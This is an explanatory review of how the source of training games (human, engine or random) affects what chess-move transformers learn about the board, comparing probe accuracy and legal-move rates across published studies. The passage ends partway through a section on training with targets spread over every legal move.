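# How the source of chess games affects what move-sequence transformers know about the board

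## Chess games as text and where the games come from

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of symbols and assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Several research groups have trained small transformers only on written chess moves, without a picture of the board or a list of rules. Most of the moves these networks produce are still legal, and researchers can often recover which piece stands on which square from a network's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). Working out the position from the moves so far is called board-state tracking.

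How well a network tracks the board depends partly on its corpus, the set of games it trains on. The games may come from amateurs on a website, collections of stronger play, engines (programs that play chess), or a program that picks legal moves at random. Strong games and random games follow the same rules but contain very different positions and moves.

### Two ways to write a move

Most game collections use Portable Game Notation, or PGN. A common opening looks like this:

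`1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`

White's pawn goes to e4, Black's pawn goes to e5, and White's knight (N) goes to f3. The Universal Chess Interface notation, UCI, writes the same three moves as pairs of squares, start and destination:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3`

PGN names the piece that moves but usually omits its starting square, while UCI gives the starting square but not the piece. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, preferred UCI because it lets an experimenter refer to a specific piece. A "B" in PGN could mean either of White's bishops, while "f1" in UCI identifies the one on that square.

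A model reads tokens, the units into which the text is cut, rather than whole moves, and research groups cut the text differently. The network in Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), which was trained on PGN, reads one character at a time from an alphabet of 32, so the opening above takes thirteen tokens, counting spaces and move numbers. Toshniwal and colleagues made each square a single token, which reduces the same opening to six. Balogh and Jelasity adopted that scheme in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). Each move is then two tokens long, or three when a pawn promotes and the record must name the new piece. About sixteen million games from the website Lichess come to 6.5 billion characters in Karvonen's PGN files and 2.3 billion tokens in Balogh and Jelasity's version, so token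 counts from different papers are not directly comparable.

### A board that appears nowhere in the text

Toshniwal and colleagues give an example that shows what the notation leaves out. Suppose the game so far is

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6`

and the next token is `f1`. Which squares can follow? White's bishop stands on f1, though no earlier token mentions f1 or a bishop; it has been there since the game began. It can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6, and that diagonal is open only because White's first move took the pawn off e2. The square g2 is just as close on the other diagonal, but White's own pawn occupies it, and no token mentions that pawn either. Had White played g2g3 in place of d2d4, the move f1g2 would be legal. The same two tokens are right or wrong depending on a move that somebody did or did not make earlier.

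Detecting other illegal moves requires knowing more of the board. Toshniwal and colleagues sort wrong destinations into four groups: squares that no type of piece could reach from the starting square, squares that the piece being moved could not reach, squares that it is blocked from reaching, and moves that leave the player's own king in check. To rule out the last group, a player has to know where several pieces are, some of them perhaps on the far side of the board.

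A legal answer in a position like this one is weak evidence of board-state tracking. Bishop to b5 is a common early move, and a model could produce it from the frequency of similar openings. This method stops working fairly early in the game. Karvonen found that by the tenth turn, each of 100 games played by the trained model had reached a sequence of moves that was not in the training corpus.

### Training, probing, rating and sampling

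These models learn only through **next-token training**. At each point in a game record, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. This minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all tokens xₜ in the corpus. The objective does not refer to the rules of chess. If strong players never make a certain legal blunder, training lowers its probability just as it does for an illegal move, and Balogh and Jelasity point out that the objective gives a model no way to tell the two apart. Random legal games largely remove this difficulty because they include bad moves as well as good ones, so the move frequencies reflect which moves are legal. This is the main theoretical reason to expect that the choice of games matters.

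A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that predicts the board state from the model's activations. The researcher freezes the trained model, runs games through it, and fits one classifier for each of the 64 squares. Each classifier picks among 13 classes: empty, or one of six piece types in either colour. In Karvonen's version, the activations at a given layer form a list A of 512 numbers, and the probe for square i computes softmax(A·Wᵢ), where Wᵢ is a 512-by-13 table of fitted weights and softmax turns the 13 results into probabilities. The probe's simplicity matters because the board is not a linear function of the move list. A probe that only adds up weighted activations cannot compute the position from the moves, so if it succeeds, the model has already done most of that computation.

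How researchers label the pieces also matters. They can label them as white and black, or as belonging to the side about to move and to its opponent. Karvonen used the second scheme, with separate sets of 64 probes for White's and Black's turns, while Balogh and Jelasity used the first.

Each probe gets two scores, square accuracy and piece accuracy. Square accuracy is the share of all 64 squares that the probe predicts correctly. It overstates the probe's performance late in the game, when most squares are empty. With ten pieces left, a probe that always predicts "empty" gets 54 of 64 squares right, or 84%. Piece accuracy counts only squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts hold one, so the same probe scores zero.

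A **rating** estimates a player's strength from game results. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above the opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. Glicko-2, which Lichess uses, also gives each rating a margin of uncertainty. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen's blog post that preceded the paper, notes a common belief that Lichess ratings run a few hundred points above those of other sites. So a Lichess player rated 1500 and an engine set to an Elo of 1500 may not be equally strong.

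**Temperature** controls how a trained model picks from its predicted probabilities. Sampling at temperature τ replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 raises the most probable to about 66%, and 0.1 raises it to above 99%. Close to zero, the model plays its most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature does not change the weights, so any difference in play between two temperatures comes from the sampling.

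### The corpora

Most of the evidence comes from five kinds of corpus. Balogh and Jelasity trained on four of them and published the fullest counts. They took their Lichess games, and their games by Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human, from Karvonen's public files. Their Millionbase games come from the database that Toshniwal and colleagues had used, and Balogh and Jelasity generated the random games themselves. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the fifth kind, Lichess games from January to October 2023, keeping only those by players below a chosen rating.

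| Corpus | Who plays | Games | Tokens | Mean length, in single moves | Ended before the rules end them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess-16M | People on Lichess, average rating 1,690 | 16,216,625 | 2.31 billion | 70.2 | 70.2% |
| Stockfish-8M | Engine rated 3200 as White, engines from 1300 to 3200 as Black | 7,946,149 after filtering; 5 million in Karvonen's post | 1.30 billion | 80.7 | None |
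| Millionbase-500k | People, in games selected for quality | 500,000 | 76 million | 74.9 | 94.4% |
| Random legal games | A program choosing legal moves at random | 500,000, 2 million or 10 million | 98 million, 392 million or 1.96 billion | 96.8 to 96.9 | None |
| Rating-capped Lichess | People rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500 | About 1 billion before the cap; no count per cap | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

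The length column counts each side's move separately, so a length of 70 means 35 turns per side. Balogh and Jelasity also dropped every game longer than 150 such moves. This probably removed more of the engine and random games, where nobody resigns, than of the human games.

Karvonen's post describes 5 million Stockfish games, but Balogh and Jelasity count 7.9 million in the files they reused. The public release most likely grew after the post, since filtering can only shrink a corpus.

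Early endings are the most visible sign of human play. People resign, agree to draws and occasionally run out of time, so the end-of-game marker can appear in a position where the rules would allow more moves, usually just after a blunder. Human corpora therefore contain fewer checkmates than one would expect from their size, and presumably fewer of the nearly empty boards that come before a checkmate. The Stockfish and random games continue until checkmate, stalemate or a draw under the rules. Balogh and Jelasity found that early endings had little effect on how easily an opponent could make a model break the rules.

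### Why a raw comparison does not isolate the source

If a model trained on human games differs from one trained on engine games, the difference can't be attributed solely to who was playing, because the datasets also differ in size, game length and skill. As the table shows, Lichess-16M has twice as many games as Stockfish-8M, and its games are 13% shorter. Its players are mostly of middling strength, with most games rated between 1550 and 1900, whereas half of all moves in the Stockfish corpus come from a single superhuman player that always has White.

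The source of the games also affects how varied the moves are, and published perplexities give a rough estimate of the difference. Perplexity measures how many equally likely tokens a model is effectively choosing among. For models trained in the ordinary way, Balogh and Jelasity report perplexities of 5.76 on the largest random corpus, 3.13 on Millionbase, 2.38 on Stockfish and 2.16 on Lichess. A move is nearly always two tokens, so squaring these numbers gives the number of plausible moves per turn. That is about 33 in random games, which is nearly every legal move, compared with 10 in Millionbase, 6 in Stockfish and 5 in Lichess. The Millionbase number is probably too high, because a model trained on only half a million games predicts less well than it could, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap between random games and the curated games played by people and engines.

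Corpus size can also affect how much training a model gets. Balogh and Jelasity trained every model on its corpus three times over, so the Lichess model processed about 6.9 billion tokens and the Millionbase model about 230 million. Karvonen trained every model on the same total, 60 billion characters, so the smaller corpora were repeated more often. Karvonen's design makes comparisons involving small corpora fairer, though repeated games are less useful than new ones.

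Some pairs of corpora allow cleaner comparisons than others. The models trained on Random-500k and Millionbase-500k had the same number of games and the same training procedure, so comparing them removes almost all of the effect of corpus size, but the games still differ in length, skill and variety. The three random corpora differ only in size, so they best measure the effect of adding games. The rating-capped corpora come from the same website and period but differ in player skill, although a lower cap may also leave fewer games. Comparisons across papers are the weakest because the models differ too. Karvonen's have 25 or 50 million parameters (adjustable weights) and take characters as input, while Balogh and Jelasity's have 86 million and take squares.

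### The Othello result

The question of human against artificial games came out of work on Othello, a simpler game than chess. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it encloses. Four squares are full at the start, so a complete game is a string of at most 60 square names. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the same small transformer on two corpora. The first was 20 million synthetic games drawn at random from the tree of all possible games, and the second was championship games from two online archives, one with 7,605 games and the other with 132,921. The usual figure of about 133,000 human games comes from the larger archive. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the championship games for validation, which left roughly 112,000 for training.

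The synthetic model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model. When Li and colleagues tried to read the board from each model, linear probes did badly on both, but a probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% of squares wrong on the synthetic model and 9.4% on the championship model. The same probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network. So the model trained on human games also carried information about the board, but much less accurately. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later studied only the synthetic model and showed that a linear probe gets more than 99% of squares right when the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

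In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a wider gap between the two models. They tested whether each model accepts the same continuations after two different openings that lead to the same board. The synthetic model usually passed, while the championship model failed for most pairs of openings. They also replaced some of each model's moves with other legal ones to push the game off its expected path. The synthetic model still produced nearly perfect games, but the championship model failed immediately.

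Neither study shows whether the human origin of the games caused the poorer results, because the synthetic corpus was more than a hundred times larger. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on equal numbers of championship and synthetic Othello games, and at 20,000 games the ranking reversed. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch made illegal moves 17.7% of the time on championship games and 26.8% on synthetic ones, and the other six models also tended to do better on championship games. With the full corpora, the models trained on synthetic games did much better, with illegal-move rates under 0.1%.

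That reversal counts against the idea that human games are simply worse training material, but only to a limited extent, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on games from its own source. Championship play is more predictable, so a model can make legal moves there with less knowledge of the board. Vafa and colleagues found failures when games departed from familiar play, and nobody has repeated that test with corpora of equal size. Othello also has too few recorded human games to build a human corpus as large as the synthetic one, whereas chess has billions. Karvonen suspected that the championship model had merely had too little data. To test this, Karvonen downloaded 16 million human chess games, 120 times the number in the larger Othello archive.

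## How accurately the board can be read from models trained on different games

Karvonen reported in a January 2024 blog post that linear probes correctly identified the contents of 98.6% of squares in a 16-layer model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, and 98.0% in an 8-layer Lichess model. For a 16-layer model trained on Stockfish games, the figure was 99.2%. The weak result from championship Othello games therefore does not hold for human games in general.

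Karvonen also fitted probes to untrained networks with random weights, and these identified the contents of about 71% of squares correctly. The score is this high because chess positions are easy to guess. At least half the squares are always empty, and many pawns and kings spend most of the game near where they started, so a probe that picked up little more than the usual content of each square would get most of the board right. Error rates are therefore more useful to compare. They were about 29% without training, 1.4% after training on Lichess games and 0.8% after training on Stockfish games.

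The later paper reports higher accuracy. Karvonen fitted the probes on 10,000 games, tested them on another 10,000, and got 99.6% for the 16-layer Lichess model and 99.1% for the 8-layer one. Scores for the untrained networks also rose, to about 75%, so something in the measurement probably changed between the two write-ups. The paper omits the Stockfish model, so that model's earlier 99.2% has no updated counterpart. The Lichess score rose by a full point between the write-ups, more than the 0.6-point lead the Stockfish model had in the first.

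Karvonen's paper also reports F1 scores for each kind of piece. F1 reaches 1 only if a classifier finds every instance and has no false positives. For the 16-layer model, F1 is between 0.983 and 0.998 for all twelve kinds of piece, and is lowest for the opponent's king and queen. For the untrained network of the same size, it is 0.82 on empty squares and between 0.47 and 0.67 on pieces. Pieces that have never moved probably raise the scores for both networks, because a probe can locate them even if the network does not track moves.

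### Why "mine" and "yours" work better than "white" and "black"

The probe computes softmax(A·Wᵢ), where A is the model's activations and each of the 13 columns of Wᵢ is a direction in activation space that represents one class. It predicts the class whose direction has the largest dot product with A. The probe can therefore identify a white knight on f3 only if some direction gives a high value whenever a white knight is there, whichever side is to move.

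The Othello model that Nanda and colleagues studied represents discs relative to the player whose turn it is, and Karvonen found the same in chess. This explains why a linear probe for fixed colours fails on positions from both players' turns. Let t be +1 on White's turn and −1 on Black's, and let m be +1 if the piece on a square belongs to the side about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The piece's colour is then t·m, with +1 meaning white. If the activations carry t and m along separate directions, a linear probe can form any weighted sum of the two, but not their product. White pieces appear at (t, m) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and black pieces at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the two colours.

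Karvonen avoids this problem by training separate probes for White's and Black's turns. Within each set t is constant, so colour depends only on m and a linear probe can read it. On White's turns "mine" and "white" are the same label, so the gain comes from separating the turns, not from the names of the classes. In the PGN text, Karvonen read the activations at the full stop after the move number for White and at the space before the move for Black. When Karvonen instead fitted a single set of probes on all turns with fixed colours, square accuracy was only 86%. This is still well above the untrained baseline, presumably because recognising an empty square doesn't require colour, and a pawn's position often indicates its colour. Karvonen guesses that the model learns one procedure for choosing a move and reuses it for both players.

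### Six corpora under one procedure

Karvonen's comparison covers two sources of games. Balogh and Jelasity probed models with the same 12-layer architecture trained on six different corpora. They read the last layer at the final token of each move. They fitted each probe on 50,000 games from the model's own corpus and tested it on 15,000 games that were not used to train either the model or the probe. The table gives their results for models trained only to predict the next token. The last column gives the average number of wrong squares out of 64, calculated from square accuracy.

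| Corpus | Square accuracy | Piece accuracy | Wrong squares per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 84.2% | 60.1% | 10.1 |
| Random-2M | 91.8% | 78.6% | 5.3 |
| Random-10M | 95.5% | 88.1% | 2.9 |
| Millionbase-500k | 90.1% | 74.7% | 6.3 |
| Stockfish-8M | 96.4% | 88.6% | 2.3 |
| Lichess-16M | 97.0% | 91.8% | 1.9 |

Their appendix labels the Lichess column "LC8M", but they did not train any model on a Lichess corpus of eight million games, so the label is almost certainly a mistake for Lichess-16M.

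Corpus size has the clearest effect. Across the three random corpora, which come from the same program, the number of wrong squares falls from ten to five to three as the number of games grows from half a million to ten million. Every model went through its corpus three times, so more games also meant more training steps, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. The three large corpora come from very different players, yet the models trained on them are within 1.5 points of one another in square accuracy.

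At half a million games, the source seems to matter more. The Millionbase model beats the random one by 6 points in square accuracy and almost 15 in piece accuracy, even though the random games are longer and supply more tokens. This agrees with Yuan and Søgaard's small-corpus Othello result, where training on championship games also gave higher accuracy. Both comparisons have the same weakness, which is that each model was tested on the kind of game it was trained on.

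Balogh and Jelasity also trained versions of the models directly to make the board readable, by including the probe's error in the training objective. Square accuracy rose to 98.3% on Random-500k, 98.8% on Millionbase-500k and above 99.9% on the other four corpora. The network is therefore large enough to hold an almost perfect linear representation of the board in its last layer whichever games it trains on, so the gaps in the table reflect how much of the board next-token training leaves in that layer.

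A further set of models learned to spread probability evenly over every legal continuation. The boards were harder to read from these models on five of the six corpora, even though this task would seem to require more knowledge of the board than predicting the likely move. On the Lichess corpus, accuracy rose from 97.0% to 97.3%. How accurately the board can be read from the last layer therefore seems to be an imperfect measure of how much of the position the network has computed.

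### Empty squares late in the game

Piece accuracy is lower than square accuracy in every row of the table, and Balogh and Jelasity's move-by-move plots show the gap widening over the course of a game. Piece accuracy falls steadily, while square accuracy stays high because captures keep adding empty squares, which the probes classify correctly.

Probe training encourages this mistake. It minimises the average error over all squares, so where the activations give only a weak signal, the safest guess is the most common class, which late in the game is nearly always "empty". Balogh and Jelasity tried to correct the bias by giving squares with pieces between 2 and 20 times as much weight, which slightly improved piece accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy. Since reweighting helped so little, the imbalance between classes is probably not the whole cause. The last layer may hold less usable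 information about pieces late in the game.

Some corpora contain emptier boards than others, which affects comparisons of square accuracy. All of a probe's errors fall on squares that hold a piece or that the probe wrongly fills with one, so dividing the square error by the piece error gives a rough estimate of how much of the board such squares occupy. For Lichess this is 3.0% divided by 8.2%, or about 24 squares out of 64, and for Stockfish it is 3.6% divided by 11.4%, or about 20. The published scores are averages over many positions, so these figures are imprecise, but the lower one for Stockfish is plausible because engine games continue to the end, while people resign with plenty of pieces left. Piece accuracy is the fairer comparison because square accuracy somewhat favors the Stockfish model.

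### Why engine and human games change places

The Stockfish model has higher square accuracy in Karvonen's post, while the Lichess model has higher accuracy in Balogh and Jelasity's table, both by 0.6 points. The studies differ in many ways, so the cause of these opposite results is uncertain, but the amount of training is the most plausible explanation.

Karvonen gave every model the same amount of training, whereas the Lichess model in Balogh and Jelasity's study processed almost 1.8 times as many tokens as the Stockfish model. The effect of this difference can be estimated from the random corpora, where five times as many tokens cut the square error from 8.2% (Random-2M) to 4.5% (Random-10M). If the error falls as a power of corpus size, the exponent is about −0.38, and 1.8 times as many tokens should multiply the error by about 0.8. That would lower the Stockfish model's square error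 from 3.6% to 2.9%, slightly below the Lichess model's 3.0%.

So the extra training could explain the whole difference in square accuracy if engine games follow the same trend as random ones, which nobody has checked. It doesn't fully explain the difference in piece accuracy, because the same calculation raises the Stockfish model from 88.6% to about 91%, still a percentage point below the Lichess model. Longer games may explain the remaining gap, since they contain more late positions, where probes identify pieces less accurately.

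Emptier boards could also have contributed to the Stockfish model's lead in Karvonen's comparison, which reports only square accuracy. If both models misread the same share of occupied squares, and the test boards differed as much as estimated above, a 1.4% error on Lichess games would correspond to about 1.2% on Stockfish games. The measured error on Stockfish games was 0.8%, so emptier boards would account for about a third of the gap.

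The studies also probe different layers. In Karvonen's models, probe accuracy peaks around layer 12 of 16 and layer 6 of 8, then declines. Balogh and Jelasity probe only the last layer, where the activations feed directly into the choice of the next token. This probably explains part of why their scores are lower overall. It would explain the reversal only if accuracy falls more in the final layers of the Stockfish model than in those of the Lichess model, and this can't be checked from their scores, which cover no earlier layer.

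The effect of labelling is harder to assess. Balogh and Jelasity used fixed colours and a single set of probes for both sides' turns, which by the algebra above should have greatly reduced their accuracy. Yet they got 97.0% on Lichess, compared with 86% for Karvonen's fixed-colour probe. They note the good scores but do not explain them. Their networks must carry colour in a form that a linear probe can read on either side's turn, perhaps because they are larger or because they take squares as input instead of characters. If fixed colours favoured either corpus, it would probably be Stockfish, where White is always the stronger engine and colour therefore carries extra information. That would work against the difference they found between the corpora.

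Each study also trained only one network per corpus and setting, so neither shows how much the scores would vary between repeated runs. A gap of 0.6 points in either direction is therefore weak evidence for ranking engine games above or below human games. The two studies agree that most of the board can be read from networks trained on millions of games from either source.

### From squares to whole boards

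One wrong square can be enough to make a move illegal, so it also matters how often a probe gets the entire board right. Neither study reports this. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of perfect boards would be the square accuracy raised to the 64th power:

0.992⁶⁴ ≈ 0.60 and 0.986⁶⁴ ≈ 0.41

Karvonen's Stockfish and Lichess models have scores that look nearly identical, but they work out to 60% and 41% of boards read perfectly. The paper's 99.6% would give 77%, and Balogh and Jelasity's 97.0% would give only 14%.

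Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. A probe that puts a bishop on the wrong square usually gets two squares wrong, and a confusing game may produce errors for many moves in a row. The average number of errors still limits how many boards can contain one, even without assuming independence. At 99.2% accuracy per square, a board has 0.51 wrong squares on average, so at most 51% of boards can contain an error and at least 49% must be fully correct. At 98.6%, the average is 0.90, and the minimum share of fully correct boards falls to about 10%. The true share could be far higher if the errors are concentrated in a few boards.

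Results from *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) can be used to check how much errors cluster. Walker and Lyons trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the position after every move, so no probe is needed. Each position has 75 labels, one for each of the 64 squares and 11 for details such as castling rights, whose turn it is and the move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right. For transformers of three sizes, the table compares the measured share of correct positions with the share expected if errors were independent. "Matched" random games are cut to the lengths of the human test games.

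| Transformer | Test games | Labels correct | States correct if errors were independent | States correct, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million parameters | Human | 95.83% | 4% | 26.7% |
| 8 million | Human | 99.45% | 66% | 74.4% |
| 8 million | Random, matched | 97.27% | 13% | 39.1% |
| 37 million | Random, matched | 99.96% | 97% | 97.4% |
| 37 million | Random, full length | 99.33% | 60% | 72.9% |

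The measured share is higher in every row, and the difference is large where errors are common. If probe errors cluster similarly, 60% and 41% are underestimates for Karvonen's models. The comparison is rough because a network trained to output the board may make different mistakes from a probe fitted afterwards.

In full-length random games, the 37-million-parameter transformer still got 93% of labels right after about 500 single moves, but practically none of its states were completely correct. Some of the errors came from the move counters, which had run far beyond the range of ordinary human games.

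### Testing each model on its own kind of game

For every corpus, the probe was tested on games from the same source that its model had trained on, and positions are easier to predict in some sources than in others. In a human game, a king on g1 soon after castling usually has a rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. A probe can use such regularities to fill in squares that the model tracks poorly. Random games break up these arrangements, so the probe has less to guess from. A higher score on human games may therefore reflect better board-state tracking, more predictable positions, or both.

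Testing an untrained network on each corpus would show how accurately a probe can guess the board when the network has learned nothing. Karvonen gives one untrained score for each network size, without separating engine games from human games, and Balogh and Jelasity report no untrained score. The 15-point gap in piece accuracy between Millionbase-500k and Random-500k is therefore hard to interpret. The improvement from Random-500k to Random-10M is easier to interpret because the test games come from the same generator.

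Walker and Lyons ran the same networks on human and random games, and the smaller networks lost more accuracy on the random games. The 8-million-parameter transformer lost almost half its score, falling from 74.4% correct states on human games to 39.1% on random games of matched length. The 18-million-parameter network fell from 99.9% to 92.5%, and the 37-million-parameter network from nearly 100% to 97.4%.

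Walker and Lyons also ruled out some simple explanations. All 1,968 distinct moves in the random test games occur in the training games, so the test contained no unknown tokens. Memorised openings don't explain the high scores on human games either. Only 17% of the human test positions followed a sequence of moves found in training, and when Walker and Lyons dropped those, the largest transformer still got 99.95% of states right. The remaining differences are in the kinds of position and the order of moves that lead to them.

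The shrinking gap at larger sizes means that a transformer can learn from human games to track random ones well. But these networks received the correct board after every move during training, and the gap could be larger for a next-token model, which doesn't. A fair comparison of the corpora would take models trained on each source, fit new probes for all of them on one shared mixture of games, and score them on the same unseen positions. Neither Karvonen nor Balogh and Jelasity did this.

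Models with similar probe scores can differ greatly in how often they produce legal games. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained some checkers models on 22,607 human games and others on 16 million random ones. Probes classified each of the 32 playable squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with comparable accuracy for the two sources. Yet the model trained on random games rarely produced a fully legal game, while the best models trained on human games usually did. The test was strict, because a single wrong character invalidated a whole game, and the random-game model may have needed more training.

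## Legal moves on ordinary games

Researchers can measure a legal-move rate without a probe by giving the model the first part of a held-out game, one absent from its training corpus, and checking its next move against the rules. A high rate shows that the model usually finds one legal move, but not that it could list the others. In many positions, a player can find a legal move while knowing only part of the board.

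### Prompts about a single piece

Toshniwal and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2021. They gave a model the first part of a game, added the starting square of the next move, and checked whether the model's most probable next token was a legal destination, as in the f1 example earlier. Their 1,000 test positions came after 51 to 100 single moves, in sequences that did not occur in training. They left out pawns, which have few possible moves.

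Each position supplied two prompts. One gave the square of the piece the player moved next, and the other gave the square of a randomly chosen piece that could legally have moved but did not.

| Training games | Legal destination, piece really moved | Legal destination, another piece | Exact move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 26.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 52.0% |

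Choosing at random among the legal destinations would match the player's move about 20% of the time, so the model learned something about which moves people prefer even from the smallest corpus. Training on more games improved every measure. But with 200,000 games, the model still made 3.5 times as many errors on pieces the player had not moved as on pieces the player had moved. Some of the unmoved pieces had no sensible move, so the model had to complete a move unlike the ones in its corpus. Kings also made up 32% of the prompts for unmoved pieces, compared with 13% of the others, and a king can easily step onto an attacked square.

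The mix of errors changed as the training corpus grew. On 1,000 prompts naming the piece actually moved, the model trained on 15,000 games made 168 moves that that type of piece could never make from its square, such as a diagonal rook move. The model trained on 200,000 games made one such move. Moves through blocked paths fell less sharply, from 48 to 10, as did moves that left the king in check, from 40 to 12. Avoiding these two errors requires knowing where several pieces are at once. When the king was already in check and the prompt named a piece other than the king, the model trained on 200,000 games left its king in check in 23 of 59 cases across the two kinds of prompt.

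Toshniwal and colleagues also tested whether a model could locate pieces. They trained more models on game records with piece letters inserted before some moves. At test time, they could then end a prompt with "N" and check whether the model predicted the square of a knight that could move. With 200,000 training games, the top prediction was right every time for the type of piece the player moved next and 99.6% of the time for other types. These models predicted where a piece was more reliably than where it could go.

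### Rates for the six corpora

Balogh and Jelasity scored whole moves, including the starting square, on 10,000 held-out games for each model. The table gives their results for next-token training. The last column is calculated from the legal-move rate and assumes that errors are independent.

| Corpus | Legal-move rate | Illegal moves per 10,000 | Chance of 40 legal moves in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
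| Random-500k | 96.3% | 366 | 23% |
| Random-2M | 99.1% | 86 | 71% |
| Random-10M | 99.9% | 14 | 95% |
| Millionbase-500k | 96.4% | 360 | 23% |
| Stockfish-8M | 99.8% | 23 | 91% |
| Lichess-16M | 99.9% | 15 | 94% |

Models trained on half a million games make almost the same number of illegal moves whether the games are good human play or random moves. Training on twenty times as many random games cuts that number by a factor of 26. On this measure, the size of the corpus matters far more than its source. Size also has a larger effect here than on the probes, whose square error fell only by a factor of 3.5 over the same range. As before, models trained on larger corpora were also trained for more steps.

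The two models may not have learned the rules equally well, despite their near tie at half a million games. Each was tested on held-out games of its own kind, and human games are easier to predict, which should help the Millionbase model. The random-game model has a different advantage. It spreads its probability over dozens of moves, so the most probable one will tend to be a move it treats as almost certainly legal. If that move is legal, the model gets a perfect score for the position, even if it is wrong about many of the others.

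Network size also affects how often a model makes legal moves. On the same Lichess games, Karvonen's 16-layer model made 99.8% legal moves and the 8-layer model 99.6%, so the smaller model made illegal moves twice as often. Memorisation cannot explain rates this high, because both models' games soon differ from every game in the training corpus.

### From single moves to whole games

A rate of 99.8% sounds nearly perfect, but a game contains many moves. If one side makes 40 moves and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are legal is

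0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92

so about one game in twelve contains an illegal move by that side. If errors cluster in a few confusing games, the share of clean games will be higher. It could also be lower, because the rate comes from positions that occurred in real games, and a model playing its own game may reach stranger ones.

Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, measured legality per game rather than per move. They made ten copies of Karvonen's 16-layer model and trained each further on the games of one grandmaster. The copies then played Stockfish at its weakest setting and forfeited at the first illegal move. Depending on the grandmaster, they played about 78% to 87% of their games without an illegal move. Games lasted at most 90 turns. A model with a 99.8% chance of making a legal move each turn would complete about 84% of 90-turn games without an illegal move (0.998⁹⁰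 ≈ 0.84), so the weaker copies must have fallen below 99.8% per move even if every game lasted 90 turns. The cause could be the extra training, which used only a few thousand games for most of the grandmasters, or the odd positions that a weak engine creates.

Illegal moves were few, but they lowered the copies' scores against Stockfish. When Frisoni and colleagues allowed only legal moves, the average score of the five best copies rose from 64% to 77%, counting a draw as half a win.

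A model can also have a high average legal-move rate while often failing in one rare kind of position. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without letting them learn from any reply to a check. When the king was in check, one such model with 64 million parameters put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for an ordinarily trained model. But check occurs on only about 7% of boards. If the model made no other errors and drew its moves at temperature 1, its legal-move rate would be 1 − 0.07 × 0.48, or about 96.6%, slightly above the rates of the Millionbase-500k and Random-500k models.

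### Comparing the whole set of legal moves

A stricter test looks at every move to which the model gives appreciable probability. Balogh and Jelasity set the threshold at 1%. Let L(s) be the set of legal continuations after the sequence of moves s, and let M(s) be the set of continuations to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.01. The overlap is the number of continuations in both sets divided by the number in either:

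overlap(s) = |L(s) ∩ M(s)| / |L(s) ∪ M(s)|

It equals 1 only if the model gives at least 1% to every legal continuation and less than 1% to every illegal one.

The probabilities in this example are invented. The bishop on f1 can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. Suppose a model trained on good players' games gives b5 75%, c4 20%, e2 3%, d3 0.8% and a6 0.2%, with the last 1% spread thinly over illegal squares. Three destinations pass the threshold and all are legal, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Another model, trained on random games, gives each legal destination 19% and gives the other 5% to g2, where White's own pawn stands. Six destinations pass and five of them are legal, so the overlap is 5/6, or 0.83. The second model scores higher even though, at temperature 1, it would play an illegal move five times as often.

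Among models trained on next-token prediction, Balogh and Jelasity found higher overlap in those trained on random games than in those trained on human or engine games. This is mostly because legal blunders are so rare in good play that training pushes their probability below the 1% threshold, as it does for illegal moves. The random games have about 33 plausible moves per turn, so a typical legal move should get a probability of about 3%, well above the threshold.

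A model that knows the rules can therefore still have a low overlap. In the example, the model of good play ranks all five legal squares above every illegal one and loses points only because d3 and a6 fall below 1%. A measure based on rank avoids this problem. Toshniwal and colleagues counted the legal destinations in each position, took that many squares from the top of the model's ranking, and recorded the share that were legal. For a model trained on 200,000 human games, the share was 85.6%, compared with 97.7% for the top choice alone. About one in seven of the selected squares was illegal, so the model's knowledge was incomplete in ways that a threshold doesn't explain. Because they trained only on human games, their results don't show how much of the gap between random and human corpora is due to the threshold.

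### Training on every legal move

Training on good games may lead a model to treat bad moves like illegal ones, and one remedy is to change the training target. Balogh and Jelasity trained a second set of models on the same games but replaced the move played with equal probabilities for the legal options at each step. At the start of a move, the target gives equal probability to every square that holds a movable piece. Once the starting square is known, it gives equal probability to each of that piece's legal destinations and, for a promotion, to each of the four pieces the pawn may become.

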